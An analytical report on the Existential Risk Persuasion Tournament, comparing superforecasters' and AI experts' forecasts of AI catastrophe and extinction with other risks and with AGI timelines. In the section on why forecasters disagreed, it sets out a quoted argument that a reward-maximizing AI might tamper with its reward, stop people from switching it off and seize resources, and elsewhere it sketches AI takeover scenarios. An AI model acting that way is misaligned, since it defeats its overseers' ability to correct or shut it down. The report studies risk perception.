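# AI extinction and catastrophe forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters and domain experts compared

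## Who took part, what they were asked and how they were scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100. The exercise, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), covered nuclear weapons, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

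The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, or about 1 in 33. Both groups were volunteers, and their forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These figures are easy to confuse with the XPT's figures for extinction from any cause, which were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of every field pooled. Even Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, once gives the all-cause figures as the AI figures in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

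Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for the grant behind the tournament in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. Many people cited Ord's estimates, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group to compare them with. The tournament's results came out in July 2023 as a working paper of some 750 pages, with a summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) then published an eighteen-page journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

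### The participants

The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research, the Good Judgment forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. Questions included who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost and whether protests would break out in a certain country. The people who answered most accurately over a year or two were named superforecasters. Their record is real, but it mostly covers geopolitics and economics, with forecasts looking roughly two years ahead at most.

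There is no comparable way to identify an expert on human extinction. FRI wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear risk or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. It also advertised the tournament publicly, under an earlier name, in a forum post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 500 people applied. Two analysts then independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history. When they disagreed, a third analyst decided after a group discussion. FRI wanted the mix of specialists to match the mix of questions. AI had the most questions, so AI experts outnumbered climate experts, for example.

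Whether an expert counts as a "domain expert" depends on the question. On the AI questions, the domain experts are the roughly 30 AI experts, and the 3% figure comes from them alone. A nuclear specialist counts as an expert from another field on those questions, and as a domain expert only on questions about nuclear war. FRI kept a separate category for general existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity as a whole.

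Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend months on a forecasting project. According to passages of the working paper that readers quote beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could have pushed the experts' forecasts up. Karger also described a selection effect that could have pushed them down, since the most worried experts may have thought their time better spent on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and did not expect to enjoy the exercise, so the superforecasters who did sign up may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody knows the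 combined effect on the forecasts.

The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's forum post on the AI results, written with Hadshar, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered each AI risk question, which is impossible if only 80 took part. If there were 89, all but one answered each question.

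### The questions and the two thresholds

Earlier estimates of AI risk were hard to compare because people used the term to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. FRI spent about six months writing definitions, and Karger says the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe is three pages long.

FRI asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". It also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. Participants gave separate probabilities for each event happening by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so a forecast for 2100 includes the chance that the event happens by 2050.

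These two thresholds are far apart. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe requires 800 million deaths, while extinction requires that fewer than 5,000 people survive. An AI disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 survivors and so would count only as a catastrophe. One team of participants, in a rationale that Hadshar quotes, pointed out that the world's uncontacted peoples alone are believed to number about ten thousand, twice the extinction limit. Someone who gives a low extinction forecast may therefore still think AI quite dangerous but doubt that it would kill people in the most remote places.

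Some outcomes that worry AI researchers fall outside both definitions, such as AI systems taking permanent control of a human population that goes on living. Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers such cases because it means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's 10% estimate for unaligned AI over the coming century is therefore not directly comparable with the XPT's extinction figures.

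Everyone answered the questions on existential risk. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024, and could answer more if they wished.

### Four stages

The tournament ran from June through October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

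At every stage, participants gave written reasons for their forecasts, more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. The "persuasion" in the tournament's name refers to this exchange of arguments, though few people changed their minds.

Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. Some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Many experts also left early. A reader of the working paper, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger concedes that this was a big problem for measuring how far debate shifts opinion, but thinks it matters less for the headline figures because the people who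 stayed hardly changed their initial forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

Tournaments normally score a probability after the event has either happened or failed to happen. A common method, the Brier score, charges the forecaster the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. The expected penalty is

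*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so reporting the probability they actually believe minimizes their expected penalty. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used one for the short-run questions and held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes.

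The method does not work for forecasts about 2100. The promise of a few dollars in 78 years will not make anyone think harder in 2022, and nobody could be paid if humanity died out. Waiting for the outcome would not settle much either. If people are still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 0.38% will receive a Brier penalty of about 0.00001 and one who said 3% a penalty of 0.0009. Both scores are excellent, and a single non-event is very weak evidence of which small probability was better. Karger acknowledges that researchers have almost no evidence on how well anyone forecasts probabilities this small.

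FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Tetlock and colleagues had proposed it shortly before the tournament, in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), for questions like these, where accuracy feedback comes too slowly to be useful. On long-run questions in the XPT, each participant gave their own belief and two predictions, one of the superforecasters' answer and one of the answer from experts in the field. Participants could earn money for the two predictions, because FRI could compare them with the groups' actual answers as soon as the tournament ended.

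Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, are asked about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Ana believes the risk is 5%, and predicts that the median forecast will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among AI experts. Ben believes it is 0.1%, and predicts medians of 0.3% and 0.2%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. If the score is the total distance from the two medians, Ana misses by 0.12 and 1 percentage points, or 1.12 in all, while Ben misses by 0.08 and 2.8, or 2.88 in all, so Ana wins the bonus. Neither her own belief of 5% nor the true risk, which remains unknown, affects the result.

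Predicting a target group's answer is meant to be informative about extinction because, if the group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work through the problem as carefully as its members will. The choice of group is essential. In Karger's counterexample, a forecaster paid to match a random New York passer-by's view of a complex subject might sensibly say 50% and stop thinking.

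Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions in three groups of 500. One group received no reward for accuracy, another earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. This gives some support for paying people to predict superforecasters' answers on questions that resolve soon. The experiment could not test whether the result carries over to rare events decades away.

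The payments also covered less than FRI's own summaries sometimes suggest. Hadshar lists incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from ordinary expert surveys, which is correct for the predictions about other people. But FRI did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own long-run beliefs, which are what the working paper mainly reports. Those beliefs include the 0.38% and 3% figures, though the people who gave them did have a financial reason to study the subject and argue well about it.

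### Why the figures are medians

FRI combines dozens of forecasts into one number by taking the median, which is the middle value when they are put in order. If five people give an extinction risk of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 2%, the median is 0.4% and the mean, the ordinary average, is 0.74%. If the fifth person said 50% instead of 2%, the mean would jump to 10.34%, far from all five forecasts, while the median would stay at 0.4%.

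The tournament did include answers like that fifth one. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one superforecaster started at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that one forecast would put the mean at about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the median, even if everyone else had answered zero.

This stability is also a drawback, because the median in the five-person example is the same whether the most worried member says 2% or 50%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention might care a good deal about that difference. A minority of superforecasters could think the danger many times greater than their group's median of 0.38%, and some AI experts could think it negligible despite their group's median of 3%.

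## The forecasts for AI, and how the gap compares with other risks

At every date, the median AI expert gave a higher probability than the median superforecaster for both catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar reports the final medians, which come from 88 superforecasters and from 30 AI experts for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The last two columns of the table show the ratio and difference between the two groups' medians.

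| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

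The ratio shrinks as the date moves further off, while the gap in percentage points grows. Which measure to use depends on the purpose.

The gap in percentage points measures how much is at stake. In a world of 8 billion people, the 0.02-point gap in the chance of extinction by 2030 corresponds to about 1.6 million expected deaths, and the 2.62-point gap for 2100 corresponds to about 210 million. It would therefore matter far more which group's forecast a government used for 2100 than for 2030.

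The ratio is roughly how strong the evidence would have to be to move one group to the other's forecast. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. A superforecaster at 0.38% would move to about 3% after seeing evidence that is eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. For the 2030 question, the evidence would have to be 200 times as likely.

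However, when probabilities are tiny, small changes in them can change the ratio a lot. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million, which was the superforecasters' median for 2030, and one in 100,000. If the median had been the second figure, the ratio would have been 20 instead of 200, but the gap in percentage points would hardly have changed. Karger and colleagues write that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups was largest for 2030, the nearest date.

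The groups also differed on when the risk would arise. The superforecasters' extinction figure rises from 0.03% by 2050 to 0.38% by 2100, so more than nine-tenths of the risk falls after 2050. For the AI experts, that share is a little under two-thirds. These shares are approximate because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The AI experts' figure for 2050 is almost three times the superforecasters' figure for 2100.

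Neither median for 2100 was extreme compared with the earlier estimates that Hadshar collects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found a 5% chance of extinction by superintelligent AI by 2100. The forecasting website Metaculus gave a 1.9% chance of an AI failure that kills more than 95% of people by 2100. Fodor's estimate was far lower, at a 0.0005% chance of unaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. The events and dates differ, so only the rough sizes of these estimates are comparable.

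### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The next table sets the AI forecasts for 2100 beside those for other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the nuclear figures in a separate post, and the pathogen figures come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
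|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens (postmortem survey) | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens (postmortem survey) | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% (all experts) | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Only the superforecaster columns show how a single group ranked the dangers. In the expert columns, AI experts supplied the first row, 13 nuclear experts the second, and seven biorisk experts the next two. Superforecasters also gave non-anthropogenic events, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction. That question excluded natural pathogens, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes.

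Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, yet thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The two rankings are compatible, because

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe).

For each risk, dividing the superforecasters' median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. That chance is about 1 in 54 for a nuclear catastrophe and about 1 in 6 for an AI catastrophe.

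The teams' written arguments suggest why. Forecasters on the nuclear questions expected a war between great powers to mainly affect the Northern Hemisphere and spare people in places like the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. An AI system might kill even those people without targeting them. One team in Hadshar's collection imagined a system that lowers atmospheric oxygen to stop metals corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others found this far-fetched. One team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down tribes in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

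The same formula helps show where the groups disagreed. For AI, the extinction ratio of 7.9 is the catastrophe ratio of 5.6 multiplied by 1.4, so the groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. For nuclear weapons, the extinction ratio of 7.4 is a catastrophe ratio of 2 multiplied by 3.7, so the larger disagreement was about whether anyone would survive such a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war.

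The forecasters who were more worried about AI catastrophe described systems that start a nuclear war, release a new pathogen or take control of supply chains. They argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal might try to stop people from switching it off, and that one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The less worried forecasters replied that the world's armed forces would resist, that AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks, and that designing, building and spreading a weapon able to kill 800 million people takes laboratory work and human help as well as intelligence.

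Whether superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI depends on the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute says they were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms", and the table confirms this. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts is barely larger for AI (7.9) than for nuclear weapons (7.4).

AI stands out in how the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' changes over time. For nuclear catastrophe, the ratio was about two for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which might mean the groups disagreed about a danger that stays much the same from year to year. For AI catastrophe, it fell from 35 for 2030 to 5.6 for 2100, which would make sense if much of the disagreement was about how soon dangerous systems would arrive.

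Some of the gap may reflect how fragile people think the world is in general, rather than their views on AI specifically. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

### The pathogen forecasts

The largest ratio in the table is for engineered pathogens, where the biorisk experts' extinction figure is 100 times the superforecasters'. It is also the least reliable, because FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament, with no written reasons, and the published medians come from the postmortem survey alone. FRI kept these questions out of the tournament because its funders worried that open discussion of how a pathogen might kill billions could generate dangerous ideas.

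Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, so the median in the second is one person's answer. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap before the tournament was closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

In the main tournament, FRI asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports medians of 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts for engineered pathogens, and 3.63% and 8.14% for natural ones. The expert medians are 2.6 and 2.2 times the superforecaster medians, close to the ratio for nuclear catastrophe.

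The groups were closer still on some specific causes of disaster. Superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and biorisk experts expected 0.5. Williams suggests that the experts' higher totals may reflect other causes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, the rows of the table overlap, since a plague that an AI designed and released could count in two of them.

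### Total risk is not AI risk

People mistake the any-cause figures in the bottom row for AI forecasts, as Karger did. FRI's announcement makes this mistake easier by attributing the pooled 6% and 20% to "the median domain expert". Quoting 6% and 1% as the AI figures doubles the AI experts' forecast and multiplies the superforecasters' by about 2.6.

FRI asked for total risk as a separate question, so the rows need not add up to the total. The superforecasters' catastrophe medians for the separate dangers add up to about 8%, close to their total of 9.05%. Their extinction medians add up to 0.47%, against a total of 1%. Dangers that FRI did not ask about may account for some of the difference. Adding medians may account for some too, because when a few people give very high answers, the medians for separate risks can add up to much less than the median for the total.

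The superforecasters rated AI the largest single extinction risk. Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI is 100 times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about five times theirs for nuclear war. Hadshar cites these figures in a post that claims Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but the figures do not support that claim for AI. Ord also puts engineered pandemics, at 3.3%, far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered nuclear war the greater risk.

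### Where participants would put money and people

In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide resources among the dangers in three ways:

- an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk
- the time of 100 new researchers with general skills
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, in a world where nobody yet spends anything on it

AI received the largest share in 11 of the 12 sets of answers from the two groups across the two surveys. The exception came in the postmortem survey, where superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

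A risk can be unlikely and still be a high priority, because the value of extra money depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a sum would remove one-thousandth of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, which governments have worked for decades to prevent, or three-thousandths of the risk from AI, where little work has been done. By the superforecasters' figures, the money would reduce nuclear risk by 0.004 percentage points or AI risk by 0.0064. It would be better spent on AI, even though the superforecasters consider nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely.

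Hadshar suggests that participants may have thought AI underfunded, which would affect the first two questions because they ask about additions to what the world already does, while the $50 billion question starts from zero. A simpler possible explanation is the wording. The $10,000 question mentions existential risk, and superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction, whereas the $50 billion question mentions catastrophic risk, for which they ranked nuclear weapons first. The surveys cannot separate the two explanations, but the wording does not explain why superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion before the tournament.

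### The same threshold in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked a different set of people about AI catastrophe through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and used the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe.

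This time FRI asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
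| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the slow scenario assumes that AI keeps improving. LEAP used a scenario of the same name in 2025, and a critical post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objected that it already described something close to human-level general intelligence by the end of 2030. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to what the experts would forecast if AI stopped improving.

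The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. FRI also calculated AI risk as a share of each expert's total risk, which is sounder than dividing one median by another. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, but it gives both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In 2026, the superforecasters' median probability for this smaller disaster was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

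LEAP's 2% and 10% are not directly comparable with the XPT's 12%, so they don't show that AI experts have become less worried. The XPT figure covers all the ways AI might develop, and each LEAP figure assumes one of them. To get a comparable number, a forecaster would have to weight the estimate for each scenario by that scenario's probability. For example, someone who gave catastrophe a 2% chance under slow progress, 5% under moderate and 10% under rapid, and who thought the scenarios 40%, 40% and 20% likely, would arrive at 4.8% overall.

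That is well below 12%, but the forecasters were also different. The XPT's figure came from 30 AI experts who had volunteered for months of debate about threats to humanity. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed a larger and more varied group of 277 experts, including 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, alongside computer scientists and people from industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Such a panel might well have given a figure below 12% in 2022 too. To show that experts had changed their minds, FRI would need answers to the same unconditional question from the same people, or at least from people chosen in the same way.

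## Forecasts of AGI, and how much of the gap they explain

AI experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, to arrive sooner than superforecasters did, but on FRI's figures this explains only a small part of why their extinction forecasts were higher. This explanation can be tested because FRI collected forecasts of both when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

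### When each group expected AGI

FRI asked about AGI in the tournament and again in the postmortem survey, an unpaid questionnaire that participants filled in between November 2022 and February 2023. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the answers to four main questions, each with a different test of whether the technology has arrived:

- Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists?
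- When will a single "advanced AI" system meet four criteria? It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.
- Will AGI arise by 2070, in the sense that cheap AI can fully replace human labour or changes the world just as profoundly?
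- Will transformative AI arise by 2070, in the sense that global real GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its earlier peak?

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 32–34 and 9 |
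| AGI by 2070 (postmortem survey) | 13% | 20% | 78 and 23 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (postmortem survey) | 3.8% | 15% | 78 and 23 |

The AI experts expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters on every question, but the forecasts varied more with the definition of AGI than between the two groups. Superforecasters thought it more likely that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 than that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070. They expected advanced AI by 2060 but gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance of arriving by 2070.

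One team pointed out that developers were unlikely to aim for exactly the four abilities in the advanced AI question, so a system might be able to meet the criteria long before anyone tested it on an old Atari game. Both groups were very unsure of the date, with 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts.

Some participants contradicted themselves. The postmortem survey also asked whether global GDP would ever exceed 115% of its earlier peak by 2100, which is the same as the transformative AI question but with a deadline 30 years later. The probability should therefore have been at least as high, but the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3%, and the AI experts' from 15% to 5%. One possible reason is that the name "transformative AI" made people think about technology, while the plain growth question made them think about economic history.

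Indirect estimates were much higher. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI needs, then estimates when developers will be able to afford it. Cotra's definition is looser, requiring an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. With some of the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that developers will be able to afford the computing power by 2070. A similar exercise, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, used a model from the research group Epoch and got a median date of 2065 from the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 from the experts'. The 13-year gap is close to the two groups' 14-year difference on advanced AI. But both models rest on many assumptions that the participants never endorsed.

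In their written arguments, the teams disagreed about when AGI would arrive largely because they gave different weight to the previous two years of AI progress. Forecasters who expected AGI sooner pointed to the latest language models and to Gato, a DeepMind system that performed many unrelated tasks. Some of them accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Forecasters who expected AGI later cited some 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI. They also doubted that spending on computing could keep growing so fast, or that enough data existed to train AI on most human behaviour.

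On the day the XPT closed, the median Metaculus forecast was 2028 for an easier version of the advanced AI question and 2040 for a harder one. Even the AI experts' forecast of 2046 was later than both.

### How much of the gap comes from timelines

The postmortem survey also asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.225% in the tournament and 1% assuming AGI by 2070, while the AI experts' was 2% and 6%. The tournament medians for these respondents were lower than those for the full groups, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

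The total risk is the sum of the risk in worlds with AGI by 2070 and the risk in worlds without it:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction, given no AGI).

For superforecasters, a 13% probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by a 1% risk in those worlds gives 0.13%. That leaves 0.095 percentage points of their 0.225% forecast for worlds without AGI by 2070. Those worlds have a probability of 87%, so the risk in them is about 0.11%. For AI experts, a 20% probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by a 6% risk gives 1.2%. Dividing the remaining 0.8 percentage points by the 80% probability of no AGI by 2070 gives a risk of 1% in those worlds.

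One can then replace the superforecasters' numbers with the experts', one at a time:

| Superforecasters' forecasts with | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.225% |
| The experts' probability of AGI by 2070 (20%) | 0.29% |
| The experts' risk given AGI (6%) | 0.88% |
| The experts' risk given no AGI by 2070 (1%) | 1.0% |
| All three changes | 2% |

If the superforecasters adopted the experts' AGI timeline, the gap would shrink by only about 4%. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' 13% instead, their figure would fall from 2% to 1.65%, which would close 20% of the gap. The second share is larger because the date of AGI matters more to someone who thinks AGI is dangerous. Either way, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be.

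The risk without AGI by 2070 has a surprisingly large effect. It covers disasters in worlds where AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100, as well as disasters caused by a less general AI. But FRI never asked for this number. It is what remains after accounting for the other figures, so it includes all their errors.

Those errors could be considerable. Medians do not multiply exactly, and the 2% comes from only 21 AI experts and the other figures from 23. Participants made their tournament forecasts before ChatGPT's release, but answered the postmortem survey around the time of its release or soon after. The wording also differs, since the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the postmortem question, as Hadshar quotes it, mentions only "human extinction" and doesn't define it. Anyone who included extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic would have overstated the risk from AI.

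If transformative AI is used in place of AGI, the experts' 15% chance and 3% conditional risk account for only 0.45 percentage points of their 2% forecast. The rest would have to come from scenarios where the jump in GDP that defines transformative AI does not happen by 2070. That is possible, since an AI could kill everyone without first causing such a jump, but it makes forecasts of economic growth a poor guide to when the danger begins.

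Superforecasters' answers imply that they would have given a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if they had been certain of AGI by 2070. That is still only half the chance that AI experts gave without assuming AGI.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and AI experts at 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore 2.3 times the superforecasters', down from 6 times for extinction by 2100. About two-thirds of the superforecasters' risk came after 2100, compared with one-seventh of the experts'. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AGI would cause extinction is therefore disagreement about how long extinction would take.

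### Why forecasters disagreed about the danger of AGI

The most detailed argument for why an AI might act against people came from one team's AI expert, whom Hadshar quotes. If developers train a system to maximize a numerical reward, a capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or switch it off, so the system could protect its reward only by stopping them. The same team added that storing an ever-growing reward might take ever more computing power, which would give the system a reason to seize resources that people need.

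Less worried forecasters replied that AI systems would have no ill will towards people, that they would gain more by controlling humans than by killing them, and that space has far more resources than Earth. The first reply does not answer the argument, which does not require ill will. The second is stronger against extinction than against other disasters, because an AI that kept humans under its control would not have made them extinct.

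Many forecasters thought extinction implausible whatever an AI's goals, because it would mean killing all but 5,000 people, including those in the most remote places. One team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if that were its explicit aim. More worried forecasters answered that an AGI could invent technologies nobody has imagined. That claim is hard to refute and hard to assign a probability to.

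Forecasters also disagreed about how much power people would give AI. The less worried expected governments to regulate AI as the danger became clear, perhaps with laws that steer researchers towards safer work. They saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would bring little benefit and a misread sensor could start a war. Others replied that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that people would give AI control of other vital systems because doing so was efficient and convenient.

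Both sides cited the state of safety research. One team thought that so much interest in the subject would produce breakthroughs, and that forecasters tend to underestimate defence. Another cited a Hypermind forecasting tournament in which participants had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one benchmark related to safety. That team acknowledged that a single benchmark is weak evidence.

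### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

After the XPT, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. FRI tested this and other explanations in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. FRI recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, whose XPT forecasts for AI extinction were below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two sides debated online and in one-to-one video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

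The project asked about existential catastrophe, which it defined more broadly than the XPT defined extinction. The definition included both human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a large population and economy in place would not count.

The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the final gap does not measure how much superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general. The project is more useful for testing four explanations of the disagreement.

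The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found moderate evidence against the first explanation, that the groups had not engaged with or understood each other. Each group could summarize most of the other's arguments. However, a reader commenting on FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics had left an important argument out of their account of the concerned group's case. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' list began with the reverse claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side may have treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to prove an exception.

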